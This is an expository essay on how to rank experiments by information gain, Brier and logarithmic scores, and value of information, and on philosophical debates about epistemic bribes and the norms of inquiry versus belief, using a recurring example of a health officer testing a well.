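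Test A leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty whatever its result, so the gain is 0.53 bits. Test B leaves none 60% of the time and a full bit otherwise, so it leaves 0.40 bits on average and the average gain is 0.60 bits. The historian should therefore prefer test B.

She would prefer test A if she measured accuracy by the Brier score, which penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a true statement gets a penalty of 0.01, and if the statement is false she gets 0.81. By her own lights, a person with credence p has an expected penalty of

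p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

This is 0.09 after test A, whatever the verdict. After test B, it is 0 if the question is settled and 0.25 if it is not, for an average of 0.10.

| Standard | Test A | Test B | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 0.53 | 0.60 | B |
| Expected Brier penalty afterwards | 0.09 | 0.10 | A |
| Value if closing the well costs 30 | 10 | 9 | A |
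| Value if closing the well costs 10 | 0 | 3 | B |

The historian's two standards favor different tests, although neither involves any practical interest in the well. The logarithmic score, on which information gain is based, gives a large reward for certainty, which only test B can provide. The Brier score gives more credit for being fairly close every time.

Both standards also depend on the question. Suppose the bacterium comes in two equally common strains, which spread in the same way and need the same treatment. A test that identifies the strain provides a full bit of information, more than either of the other tests. If the strain is unrelated to the source of the illness, this information is worth nothing to an officer deciding whether to close the well. If instead a doctor's drugs worked on only one strain, it might be worth a great deal to the doctor.

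### Bernardo's argument for the logarithm

Lindley's student José Bernardo tried to justify using entropy rather than some other measure. In *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), he began from the fact that scientists seldom have a clear idea how useful their results will be. He suggested treating the report of a result as a decision, in which a scientist states a probability for each possible answer and gets a score that depends on those probabilities and on which answer is true.

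A later essay with the same title, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, explains what Bernardo required of the score:

- It must be strictly proper, so that stating her real probabilities, and nothing else, gives the scientist the best expected score. A penalty equal to the plain distance from the truth would fail. With a credence of 0.7, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1, so she would do better to exaggerate.
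- It must be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability she gave to the true answer, and not on how she divided the rest among the false ones.
- It must be smooth, so that it has no sudden jumps as her stated probabilities change.

Bernardo proved that any such score has the form

c × log q(t) + b(t),

where t is the true answer, q(t) is the probability she gave it, and c is a positive constant. The term b(t) does not depend on her report. It can represent how glad she is that t is true, such as an officer's relief if the well is clean. This term makes no difference to her choice of experiment, because before she runs one, the average of her possible later credences equals her present credence. She therefore expects the same amount of relief whichever test she orders. What remains is c times the expected information gain, so choosing the most informative experiment is the same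 as maximising expected utility under the logarithmic score.

According to the essay, locality is harder to motivate than properness. Suppose the well is the source, and the scientist gave it a probability of 0.6. If she split the remaining 0.4 evenly between the grain and the milk, the Brier penalty, summed over the three answers, is 0.24. If she put all of it on the grain, the penalty is 0.32. The two reports get the same logarithmic score. Someone interested only in how well she predicted the truth may find that reasonable, but a miller might think the second report was worse.

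Locality also doesn't help in choosing between scores when there are only two possible answers. The probability of the false answer is then one minus the probability of the true answer, so the Brier score, like the logarithm, depends only on the probability of the true answer. It is also strictly proper and smooth. Bernardo's result therefore gives the historian no reason to prefer test B for her yes-or-no question about the well, although it would favour the logarithm if she were choosing among the well, the grain and the milk.

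### When everyone should prefer the same experiment

Some experiments are better than others whatever the inquirer wants. Suppose a careless clerk copies out the verdicts of test A but reverses a quarter of them at random. His copies are right 70% of the time. Anyone with the original verdicts could produce equally bad copies by reversing a quarter of them at random herself, so she could achieve anything with the originals that she could achieve with the copies. If both cost the same, nobody has a reason to prefer the copies.

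Statisticians call one experiment a garbling of another if someone could reproduce it in this way, by randomly altering the other's results without knowing the truth. The American statistician David Blackwell proved that this is the only way one experiment can be at least as good as another for every decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it for questions with two possible answers, such as whether the well is the source, and he later extended the proof to more. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the theorem in three equivalent forms. Experiment X is at least as informative as experiment Y if and only if

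- every decision-maker, whatever her prior, options and utilities, can expect to do at least as well with X as with Y;
- Y is a garbling of X; and
- X reduces expected uncertainty at least as much as Y on every measure of uncertainty that no experiment can be expected to increase.

It is easy to show that garbling implies the other two conditions, as in the clerk example, but hard to show that if Y is not a garbling of X, some decision-maker would do better with Y than with X.

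Neither test A nor test B is a garbling of the other. Test B sometimes proves the answer, and no random alteration of test A's fallible verdicts could do that. Someone with test B could toss a coin whenever it gave no result, but she would then be right in the 60% of cases that test B settles and half of the others, for a total of 80%, which is short of test A's 90%. If test B settled the question 80% of the time, tossing a coin in the remaining cases would reproduce test A exactly, and everyone should prefer test B at the same price.

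Most pairs of experiments, like the original A and B, have no ranking that holds for everyone. Information gain still ranks every pair, which can conceal disagreement. QuantEcon gives an example of two tests with equal information gains. In the case of the well, one test can only rule it out as the source, and does so half the time if it is not the source. The other can only confirm that it is the source, and does so half the time if it is. Starting from a credence of 0.5, each test gains about 0.31 bits. If closing the well costs 20, the test that can rule it out is worth 5 and the other is worth nothing, since the officer would close the well whatever the result. If closing costs 60, the first test is still worth 5, but the second is worth 10.

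Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, concludes that no single number can fully capture the information in an experiment. Anyone who wants to rank all experiments has to pick the aspect of information she cares about most, whether the measure is practical or theoretical. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, argues that there is no sharp distinction between measures of information that use a person's utilities and those that use only her probabilities. All the measures of tests A and B subtract the average uncertainty after the experiment from the uncertainty before it, and they differ only in the definition of uncertainty. For Lindley it is entropy, for the Brier score it is p(1 − p), and for the officer it is the expected cost of her best available act, which is the smaller of 30 and 100p.

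### What someone has to choose first

Before anyone can say which of two such experiments is better, someone has to settle four things:

- The quantity of interest, such as the source of the illness or the strain of the bacterium.
- The score by which to judge the answer. In the historian's case, this alone decides between test A and test B.
- The costs, including the price of the tests and the harm that a wrong decision would do. The historian can leave out the harm, but she still has to pay the laboratory.
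- The horizon, or how many further experiments to take into account.

The horizon matters because a test that is worthless alone can be valuable as a first step. When closing the well costs 10, test A is worth nothing. But suppose the officer can run it twice, on separate samples with independent errors. There is a 41% chance that both results will clear the well, which would lower her credence to about 0.01 and let her safely leave the well open. The pair of tests is worth 3.6, but an officer who looked only one step ahead would see no benefit in the first test.

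This is also a problem for Peirce's procedure, which compares studies by their next step and assumes that each step adds less than the one before. According to QuantEcon, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found in 1984 that the value of information generally rises slowly at first, then faster. As the price of information falls, a buyer may therefore go straight from wanting none to wanting a substantial amount. Peirce recognised that some kinds of information are useful only in combination, and the officer can still use his rule if she treats the two samples as a single purchase, but she has to look far enough ahead to know that the samples are useful together.

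Researchers in machine learning make the same choices when they build systems that select their own data. In active learning, a model picks the examples most useful for people to label. A popular method was to pick those expected to give the most information about the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In 2023, Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues pointed out that this can favour examples with little relevance to the predictions that users want. A model that has to recognise common animals could learn a lot about its parameters from very strange pictures without getting better at recognising those animals. They kept Shannon's measure of information but applied it to the predictions instead of the parameters, and found that models trained on the resulting examples usually predicted better.

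Daolang Huang and colleagues argued in 2024 that experiments chosen for information gain can be poor guides to a later decision, such as which treatment to give a patient. They trained a system to choose experiments by how much the results would improve that decision, a measure equivalent to the value of information.

Information gain is still a natural choice when someone else has fixed the question. In 2025, Deepro Choudhury and colleagues used it to help language models play Twenty Questions. The program uses a language model to propose possible answers and candidate questions, estimates how much each question would be expected to reveal, and asks the best one. If every answer is certain to be truthful, the best yes-or-no question is one that divides the remaining probability in half, for a gain of one bit. The program did much better than the same models did when simply told to ask good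 questions. Choudhury and colleagues also used the method to find out people's preferences, such as their taste in films. In both tasks they had told the program what to find out. (Other researchers have trained machines with information gain itself as the reward.)

### Whether accuracy is a preference

One could object that choosing a score is nothing like wanting the well to be clean, because a standard of accuracy is not a preference about the world. On this view, the historian can use the standard to choose experiments without favouring one answer over another.

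Much of this is right. A proper score gives her no reason to misreport what she believes, and the logarithmic and Brier scores treat the two answers symmetrically. Bernardo's proof shows that even an officer who badly wants the well to be clean can set this wish aside when she chooses between tests, since the tests do not change whether it is clean. Good's theorem also has a counterpart for people who care only about their state of belief. In *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning*, Myrvold (2010) argues that free learning can never be expected to lower epistemic value, provided that the standard of value is stable, which roughly means that nobody should want to change her credences without new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* holds that such arguments can support norms for gathering evidence as well as for responding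 to it.

But wanting accuracy does not settle which test to order. Two historians who care only about the truth about the well, and who make no mistake about the evidence, could still choose different tests. One would choose test A because she measures accuracy with the Brier score, while the other would choose test B because she uses the logarithmic score.

A practical person can choose between them. Levinstein, in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses a theorem of Mark Schervish's to argue that the right score for someone depends on the kinds of decision she expects to face. Suppose the officer does not yet know what closing the well will cost, and considers every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely. On average, test A is then worth 8 and test B 7.5. The Brier score gives the same ranking because it also weights all these decisions equally. The logarithmic score ranks test B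 higher because it gives extra weight to decisions in which closing costs almost nothing or almost as much as leaving a bad well open. In those decisions, only near certainty would change what she does.

On Levinstein's approach, preferences about the world enter through the choice of score, even though the score itself does not include a preference for a clean well. Someone who values accuracy for its own sake can reject this and defend one score on purely epistemic grounds, as Bernardo tried to do with locality. She would still have to choose a question, since neither score gives her a reason to care about the source of the illness rather than the strain.

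The objection therefore shows that an inquirer can choose experiments without a preference about the answer. It does not show that she can choose them without any goal. She must want to be accurate about one thing rather than another, and she has to weigh different kinds of accuracy against one another. She also has to accept what the experiment does to other people. If the most informative experiment were to leave the well open for another month and count the sick, neither the logarithmic nor the Brier score would give her a reason to object. (Who should carry out an experiment that somebody else has ranked is a separate question.)

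## Whether some truths may be sacrificed for others

Inquirers can rank experiments by how accurate they expect to be after each one. Epistemic consequentialism applies similar reasoning to belief itself. On this view, accuracy makes beliefs good, and a belief, or the act of forming it, is right because it promotes accuracy. Most versions include two goals, believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. Philosophers usually credit William James with the reason for having both, which is that someone could achieve the first alone by believing everything and the second alone by believing nothing.

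This way of thinking suits inquiry. Suppose the health officer's town has twenty wells and she has one day to test them. She can test a single well so carefully that she is almost sure to get it right, or test all twenty with a quick method that is right 90% of the time. With the quick method, she can expect eighteen right results and two wrong ones, and hardly anyone would blame her for accepting the errors. She could also spend the day training an assistant, and stay ignorant about every well for now in order to know more next week.

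### The scientist and the grant

Trades of this kind look much worse when someone makes them with a single belief. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, discusses an example that goes back to the philosopher Roderick Firth. After long and careful thought, a scientist has concluded that God does not exist. She wants a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and she is too bad a liar to fool its review board. If she won the grant, her research would give her many new true beliefs about important matters and correct many false ones. Should she come to believe in God?

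Suppose a person could gain many true beliefs by adopting one that is probably false. She may have a practical reason to adopt it, but most people would deny that her belief would be justified, even though she would apparently be promoting accuracy.

Berker concludes that a belief's effects on the accuracy of beliefs in other propositions are irrelevant to assessing it. He calls this the separateness of propositions, after the complaint that utilitarian ethics ignores the separateness of persons. A surgeon ignores the separateness of persons if he kills a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. Berker thinks the complaint is even stronger for belief. Everyone accepts some trades between people, but he holds that no gain in accuracy elsewhere can justify a belief.

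### The garden of imps

Hilary Greaves described a more exact case in 2013. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − q/2, where q is her credence that there is a child in front of her. Each of the ten therefore has an even chance of coming out if she believes her eyes (q = 1), but is certain to come out if she can persuade herself that no child is there (q = 0).

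Emily's Brier penalty, the squared distance of her credences from the truth, is lower if she deceives herself. With honest credences, she is certain of the child in view and has a credence of 0.5 for each of the ten other children coming out, so she is off by 0.5 on each one whether or not that child comes out.

| Emily's credences | Penalty for the child in view | Penalty for the ten others | Total |
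|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Denies the child in view | 1 | 0 | 1 |

She could also deceive herself by degrees. If she always matches her credences about the ten to their real chances, her expected penalty is

(1 − q)² + 10 × (q/2) × (1 − q/2) = 1 + 3q − 1.5q².

This falls steadily as q goes from 1 to 0, so Emily does best by completely denying that the child is there. Greaves calls the offer an epistemic bribe. Emily gets her ten accurate credences at the same time as the false one, whereas the scientist has to wait years for the reward.

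### Taking the bribe, or counting again

Some consequentialists accept such trades. Carr, in *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief*, cites Richard Pettigrew and Daniel Singer, and notes that those who accept the trades sometimes try to explain away the feeling that such trades are wrong. Their position is consistent, but it makes "rational" much less useful as a description of beliefs. People want to know which beliefs are rational partly to know which ones to rely on. If Emily has taken the bribe, a cyclist coming down the path shouldn't rely on her belief about whether a child is in the way.

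Carr suggests that the appeal of the trade is practical. If Emily happens to want as much accuracy as possible, she has a practical reason to take the bribe, just as she might if it were cash. It does not follow that her new credences are epistemically rational.

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, argue that a consequentialist should refuse this particular bribe, because the calculation above leaves out most of what Emily would get wrong. Anyone who denies that the first child is there must also deny that the first and second children are both there, along with many other compound claims. There are 2,048 possible combinations of which of the eleven children are outside. Honest Emily spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 combinations that include the child in view. Exactly one of these is true, so her total penalty over all the combinations is

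1023 × (1/1024)² + (1023/1024)² = 1023/1024,

or just under 1. If she takes the bribe, she has a credence of 1 in a false combination and 0 in the true one, for a penalty of 2. Joyce and Weatherson prove that counting every proposition she could build from these combinations gives the same ratio. On this count, the bribe slightly more than doubles her inaccuracy. Adding children to the summerhouse would not help, since her honest penalty would always stay below 1.

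Joyce and Weatherson give an everyday reason to include vast numbers of compound claims in measuring Emily's accuracy, even though she will never consider them. Suppose one forecaster expects a single storm this week, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Another gives no chance of a storm on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, the first forecaster gets a penalty of 1.125 and the second a penalty of only 1, although only the first expected a storm.

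But they admit that their argument does not rule out every bribe. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in one claim and 0.5 in another, and both match the real chances. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the second claim is sure to be true and she can be certain of it. If the two claims are independent, her expected penalty over the four combinations falls from 0.59 to about 0.18. Consequentialists who count compound claims therefore avoid endorsing the most flagrant self-deception, but they can still endorse a small amount of it.

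Joyce and Weatherson also think that Berker's principle is too strict. They imagine a forecaster with a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it will not. His average Brier penalty is 0.26 whatever the weather, and he could reduce it to 0.25 by changing both credences to 0.5. This would move one credence further from the truth, sacrificing accuracy about one proposition for accuracy about the other, but he should surely make the change anyway. Berker can agree, because he allows that rationality may require certain combinations of attitudes whether or not they promote anything of value. But he then has to say which combinations it requires without appealing to accuracy, and Joyce and Weatherson suspect that nobody could defend the laws of probability that way.

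### Counting only the present, or judging methods

Other consequentialists try to avoid these trade-offs by redefining the goal. Richard Foley, for example, describes it as now believing what is true and now not believing what is false. On this account, the scientist's future discoveries can't justify her present belief in God. Berker objects that deliberation takes time, and that a person thinking about a hard question wants to be right when she finishes, not at this instant.

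Berker also argues that people can make bad trades at a single moment. Suppose someone finds three claims equally plausible and knows that exactly one is false. If she believes all three, she gains two truths for one error, but Berker thinks she should suspend judgement. This example is a problem only for consequentialists who count beliefs as simply true or false. Under the Brier score, certainty in all three claims has a penalty of 1, while a credence of 2/3 in each has a penalty of about 0.67, so the less certain credences are more accurate.

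Another of his examples is harder to deal with. A man comes to believe that a woman loves him by pulling the petals off a daisy. He is extremely good at observing his own mind, and at the same moment he forms ten true beliefs about this belief, ten about each of those, and ten more about each of those. He would not have formed these 1,110 true beliefs without his groundless belief about the woman.

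Process reliabilists, such as Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if it results from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. They usually count only the beliefs that a process produces directly, which excludes both the scientist's later discoveries and the man's beliefs about his own mind. Berker replies with the example of a person who concludes that every whole number she considers is not prime. She is right about 83% of the numbers up to 1,000 and 92% of those up to a million, and the proportion approaches 100% as the range grows. But her belief that 7 is not prime is plainly unjustified.

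A reliabilist could say that the relevant process is narrower, such as judging single-digit numbers in this way, which is unreliable. Berker answers that similar examples exist however narrowly reliabilists define the process. He thinks his example shows that reliabilists sacrifice the truth about 7 for truths about other numbers. But her mistake seems to have more to do with evidence. If she knew only that someone had picked a number at random from the first million, a credence of 0.92 that it was not prime would be right. She goes wrong with 7 because she knows which number it is and ignores what she could easily work out about it.

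This suggests that consequentialists should recommend following the evidence as the method most likely to lead to the truth, an option that *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes. They would then get the right answers about the scientist, the daisy and the number 7. But they would still have to explain why nobody should make exceptions. People would form more accurate beliefs if they followed the evidence except in gardens with mind-reading children than if they always followed it. If a consequentialist rejects this exception because Emily would be ignoring what she sees, he values evidence for its own sake, not only as a means to accuracy.

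### Fitting the world or shaping it

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, keep accuracy as the fundamental value but distinguish two ways of applying it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If his list says butter and he picks up margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record, and she should correct it rather than switch the goods in his basket.

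Konek and Levinstein treat beliefs like the detective's record. They hold that we should judge an act by its consequences but a state of belief by how well it fits the facts, even facts the belief helped to cause. If Emily wants only accuracy, taking the bribe is her best act, but it puts her in an irrational state. All eleven children are outside, and she is certain that one of them is not there. Certainty about all eleven would fit the facts perfectly. She cannot reach that state without changing the facts, because if she believed the child in view was there, the other ten would no longer be sure to come out. Konek and Levinstein still count her belief as irrational, because they judge it by its fit with the facts as they are and not by what would happen if she changed her mind.

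This explains what is wrong with Emily's belief, but it also means that pursuing accuracy can require irrationality. If Emily cared only about accuracy, she ought to put herself in a state that she ought not to be in. It is also unclear whether this view is still a form of consequentialism. Joyce and Weatherson defend a similar rule, to have the credences that best track the truth right now, and point out that someone following it does not care about the consequences of her beliefs.

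In *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, Schwarz denies that the problem arises because beliefs can affect the world. In his view, Emily would be irrational because her belief would conflict with her experience. Suppose the ten children had already decided what to do, and the imps offered to give Emily true beliefs about them if she believed that the child she sees isn't there. The trade would seem just as bad, although her beliefs would have no effect on the children. Konek and Levinstein could still explain why, since whatever Emily believed about the ten, she could expect her beliefs to fit the facts better if she also believed what she sees. But she can judge this only from her evidence, so their explanation is closer to Schwarz's than it first appears.

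### Finding truths and making them

Carr rejects consequentialism about accuracy for both belief and inquiry, though she finds it tempting to keep it for inquiry alone. Under that compromise, people would have to believe what their evidence supports, but they could do whatever would make them most accurate in the long run.

She imagines a biologist who finds an isolated patch of land with its own plants and animals. If the biologist watches it, she will remain uncertain about much of its future. If she burns it to ash, she can predict its future almost perfectly. She would end up with more accurate beliefs by burning it, but no norm of inquiry requires her to. (To anyone who objects that ash is disorderly and hard to describe, Carr offers the option of turning the whole patch into diamond and burying it in concrete.)

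Carr concludes that people can gain true beliefs by discovering truths or by creating them, but that only discovery counts as success in inquiry. She does not object to experiments, although they change the world too. If the officer asks whether there will be new cases next week, closing the well partly determines the answer. If the officer asks whether new cases would stop if someone closed the well, closing the well helps her discover the answer without changing it.

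It is harder to say why creating truths should be bad for an inquiry, and not merely useless to it. Carr suggests, as one answer, that an inquirer should care about accuracy only on matters she cannot now affect, including what would happen if she did one thing or another. The biologist already knows what would happen if she burned the patch, and if she burned it, she could no longer learn what would have happened if she had watched. But accuracy alone does not explain why only some truths should count. The suggestion also does not work for belief, because people have to be rational about things they can control too. Carr leaves the question open.

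Her distinction does not explain the grant case. The scientist would discover the truths in her later research in the ordinary way rather than create them, although she would be using a laboratory she got by believing something against her evidence.

### Choosing evidence and choosing beliefs

The officer with twenty wells and the scientist with the grant both accept errors for the sake of other truths, but the officer chooses which evidence to get and then believes what it supports. She expects about two of her results to be wrong but does not know which, and each well's test result makes her belief about that well reasonable. It would be quite different if she believed a particular well was clean, against its test result, because a donor had promised her more tests in return.

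One way to tell the two kinds of choice apart is to recall that, before a test, an inquirer's possible later credences average out to her present one. For a hypothesis H and possible results e,

Σₑ P(e) × P(H | e) = P(H).

A test might be equally likely to raise the officer's credence from 0.5 to 0.9 or to lower it to 0.1. She can choose the test because she wants to know the answer, but she cannot expect it to move her towards a particular answer. Emily, by contrast, knows the bribe would take her credence in the child from 1 to 0, and the scientist knows she would go from disbelief to belief.

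This test also helps with a device that David Christensen imagined in 2000 and that Schwarz compares with the imps. An amateur fish enthusiast meets an expert at a party and has a machine that finds a claim about fish on which they disagree, then replaces his belief with the expert's. Christensen thinks it would be rational to use the machine, and Schwarz is inclined to agree. The man would be choosing to change a belief, but he does not know beforehand which one, and he has good reason to think that the expert is right. Using the machine is much like asking her a question. Schwarz points out that if the man later finds that he believes emperor angelfish have blue stripes, his belief is evidence that they do.

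The example is harder if the machine also makes the man forget that he used it, and gives him one false belief among many true ones. Schwarz still thinks he may use it. He suggests that many truths about fish might make up for one falsehood about fish, but that no number of truths about children at play could make up for believing that one's senses are unreliable. If so, Berker is wrong to forbid all trades. But only the decision to use the machine seems reasonable here. Afterwards the man would be certain of a falsehood for which he had never had any evidence, and his good decision would not justify that belief.

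People can also abuse their freedom to choose evidence. Suppose the scientist attends the organisation's services for a year and reads only books by believers, hoping to become one. If she expects to end up believing whether or not God exists, she is choosing her belief, only more slowly, rather than testing it. If she thinks the year could leave her more or less convinced, and is ready to accept either result, she is gathering evidence, even if she goes only for the money.

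## Rules for inquiring and rules for believing

An epistemic norm is a rule about what to believe given one's evidence, while a zetetic norm is a rule about how to conduct an inquiry. The health officer with twenty wells to test followed a zetetic norm when she chose the quick method, and an epistemic norm when she believed its results. Philosophers disagree about whether the two kinds of rule can conflict and whether rules of inquiry belong to epistemology.

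### What makes someone an inquirer

Jane Friedman (2024), in *inquiry in epistemology*, imagines three versions of the fictional detective Inspector Morse, each investigating the murder of an Oxford doctor. The first is simply doing his job. The second shot the doctor himself and investigates only to avoid suspicion. The third is innocent, but an enemy has planted false memories and evidence that convince him he is guilty. All three question the same witnesses and collect the same objects, but only the first is inquiring into who killed the doctor.

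Friedman holds that nobody can inquire into a question without an interrogative attitude, a state of mind directed at the question, such as wondering, being curious or deliberating. Understanding a question is not enough to have this attitude, because a person can understand "What kind of flower is that?" without wanting to know. When someone has an interrogative attitude towards a question, Friedman describes the question as being on that person's research agenda.

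This condition helps settle which actions count as inquiry. In *Interventions in inquiry*, Carr (2025) points out that everything people do gives them evidence. When she ate tacos, for example, she learned that the salsa had not gone bad. If that made her lunch an act of inquiry, every action would be one. Friedman's condition excludes the lunch unless Carr was wondering about the salsa. The condition also implies that a technician who tests the officer's water sample for his wages, without wondering about the illness, is not himself inquiring into its source. He is still doing part of the officer's inquiry, so people can do work directed by someone else's curiosity without sharing it.

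Friedman thinks belief and suspended judgement are positions in an inquiry. On her view, someone who believes an answer treats the question as settled, while someone who suspends judgement leaves it open. But Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, notes that people may neither settle a question nor inquire into it, because they think it is not worth the effort or that they cannot make progress. For example, a person may have no opinion about whether the number of pebbles in a river is even, yet not be wondering about it.

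### Counting the windows

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that ordinary rules for belief conflict with rules for inquiry. She imagines being in the window business and needing to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts for an hour. In that time she could also learn a great deal from watching the crowd, or by reasoning from what she already knows. If she sees somebody walking a dog, for example, she could conclude that the animal is not a peacock or a polar bear. To get the count right, she has to ignore nearly all of this.

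Her argument uses two norms:

- The zetetic instrumental principle, or ZIP: anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out.
- The evidential permission: anyone who has excellent evidence for a statement may come to believe it.

The conflict then follows in a few steps.

1. She wants to know the number of windows by the end of the day, and she cannot find out without counting carefully for an hour.
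2. By ZIP, she ought to spend the hour counting.
3. If a person ought to do something, she is not permitted to do anything that would prevent it.
4. Beyond a certain point, forming beliefs about the passers-by would ruin the count, so she is not permitted to form them.
5. She has excellent evidence about the passers-by, so by the evidential permission she may form those beliefs.

She is therefore both permitted and forbidden to form the same beliefs. The argument does not assume that people must believe everything their evidence supports. For epistemologists who think that evidence does impose requirements, the conflict is worse, because she would have to break one rule to follow the other.

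One might read ZIP as requiring people either to take the means to answering a question or to give the question up. Someone inquiring about the windows could then satisfy ZIP by losing interest in them. Friedman replies that people sometimes need an answer, or have excellent reason to want one, and in those cases losing interest is not enough to satisfy the requirement.

She considers living with contradictory norms, denying that ZIP is an epistemic norm, and rejecting ZIP altogether, but she prefers to give up the evidential permission. People would then be permitted to believe what their evidence supports only when this serves their inquiries in the right way. She thinks epistemology should guide people from the moment they want to know something, not only when they form a belief.

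She admits that the revision conflicts with common assumptions about knowledge and justification. Suppose a diner who should be working out her share of the bill listens to the next table instead, and learns that someone there had twenty-eight people over for Thanksgiving. She now knows this. Epistemologists usually accept that a person is justified in believing whatever she knows, and that if a belief is justified, then it was permissible to form it. If the diner was not permitted to form her belief, one of these principles must be false.

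### One set of rules or two

Domínguez, in *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, draws a dilemma from Friedman's work. We must either accept that epistemic norms and norms of inquiry are the same and revise the ordinary norms for belief, or reject that revision and explain what is wrong with the reasons for identifying the two. He chooses the second option and supports it with two cases. Erika, out for a walk with nothing else to do, wonders whether her favourite film is showing. She checks the cinema's reliable website and comes to believe that it starts at eight. Eric, an estate agent, wonders the same thing and forms the same belief from the same website, but he does this five minutes before meeting two buyers, when he should be checking the property for problems. As a result, he never checks the bathroom. On Friedman's view, Erika was permitted to form her belief but Eric was not, even though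 they have the same evidence and their situations seem to differ only in practical ways.

Friedman could accept this verdict, since the distracted diner is in the same position as Eric. But Eric's mistake was to look up the film at all. A friend who wanted to see it could rely on his belief just as much as on Erika's, and calling his belief impermissible obscures this.

Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, would say that Eric inquired badly but ended up with a rational belief. He compares such cases with practical decisions. Mudge sees a child drowning, tosses a coin to decide whether to help, and saves the child because the coin lands heads. She ought to have intended to save the child, but she ought not to have decided by tossing a coin. The reverse can also happen. A lifeguard who sees a dozen swimmers caught in a riptide heads for the nearest one without comparing them, although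 she could have seen that another was in more danger. She was right to decide this way because she had to be quick, but she ought to have gone to the other swimmer first. Thorstad thinks these verdicts are uncomfortable but consistent, because they are answers to different questions. He also points out that leading defenders of evidentialism, the view that a belief's justification depends on its fit with the evidence, never meant it as a theory of how to inquire.

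Friedman anticipates part of this reply. She finds it awkward that someone might be permitted to have a belief but not to form it. But this is no odder than being allowed to own a book without being allowed to leave work to buy it.

A harder problem for Thorstad is that rules of inquiry can also apply to beliefs. Falbo's *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* (2023) describes Enzo, a scientist who can concentrate only if he believes that his colleagues like him, although he has overwhelming evidence that they don't. If his research requires that belief, ZIP supports it but his evidence counts against it. Both verdicts are about the same belief, so separating beliefs from inquiries doesn't remove the contradiction.

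Falbo's solution is to classify the norms of inquiry as practical. On this view, Enzo has a practical reason for an epistemically irrational belief, much as a mother might have a practical reason not to believe proof of her son's crime. Friedman called ZIP epistemic because it helps people gain knowledge. Falbo replies that the subject of a goal does not determine what kind of norm governs its pursuit. Someone who wants to cook a gourmet dinner has a reason to go shopping, but explaining that reason does not require a special category of gastronomic norms. She adds Sophie Horowitz's objection that if every norm that helps inquiry were epistemic, there would be epistemic norms about eating sandwiches, since hungry people think badly.

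According to Falbo, Christoph Kelp answers this by comparing inquiry to chess. He calls knowledge the constitutive aim of inquiry, meaning that nobody can inquire without aiming at it. Shoppers can have different aims, such as getting food or detergent, but a detective who peers at a bloodstain through a magnifying glass without trying to find anything out is not inquiring. For Kelp, inquiry has its own rules about which moves to make, such as when to open or close a question, just as chess has its own rules, none of which requires a hungry player to eat.

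Falbo objects that baseball, snooker and Pokémon would then each have a separate domain of norms, on a par with epistemology. She also notes that people designed chess but not inquiry, and that American schools serve meals partly to help pupils learn. The point about meals is weak, since a chess club can feed its players without the meals becoming part of the game. The comparison with other games is more damaging, because the rules of chess give someone a reason to protect her king only if she has a reason to play. Kelp's rules would likewise guide only people who already had a reason to inquire, and that reason is often practical.

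Carr takes a position between these. She regards norms of inquiry as a distinct kind of pragmatic norm, identified by the value they serve, such as accuracy. In research on animals, for instance, what is best for inquiry can conflict with what is morally right. Falbo could accept such conflicts, because practical reasons often conflict.

Friedman can still ask her critics why anyone should follow epistemic norms if they do not help people to inquire. Falbo suggests that they may be like moral norms, which apply to people whether or not they serve anyone's goals. She adds that most beliefs do not come from inquiry. For example, if a fly lands on her arm, she rationally believes that it is there, although she had not been inquiring about it.

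In her later paper, Friedman argues that it is arbitrary to assess beliefs epistemically but not the other parts of an inquiry, since believing is itself a position in inquiry. But parts of the same activity can have different standards. A receipt is part of a shopping trip, but whether it is correct depends on the goods and their prices, not on whether the trip was sensible.

### Checking what one already knows

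One proposed norm of inquiry, the ignorance norm, forbids people to inquire into a question if they know the answer. Friedman accepts this norm because she thinks it is incoherent to wonder about a question while treating it as settled. Peirce similarly thought that inquiry ends when doubt ends.

A simple argument for the ignorance norm is that people may use what they know as a premise, so anyone who knows that the well is the source can reason "The well is the source, therefore the well is the source" and stop inquiring.

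A case from Jessica Brown, which Weatherson discusses, seems to be a counterexample. A surgeon sees a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient anaesthetised, she consults the notes again. A student asks whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. A nurse answers that of course she does, but imagine if she removed the wrong one. Most people would agree that the surgeon knows and that she should check.

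Defenders of the ignorance norm can deny that she knows which kidney it is, or say that she is really asking whether she remembers the morning correctly. Even if people can inquire only into questions they have not settled, the second reply lets her inquire into her memory while the question about the kidney stays settled. But her answer to that question comes only from her memory of the morning, so it is hard to see how she could seriously doubt her memory without reopening the question.

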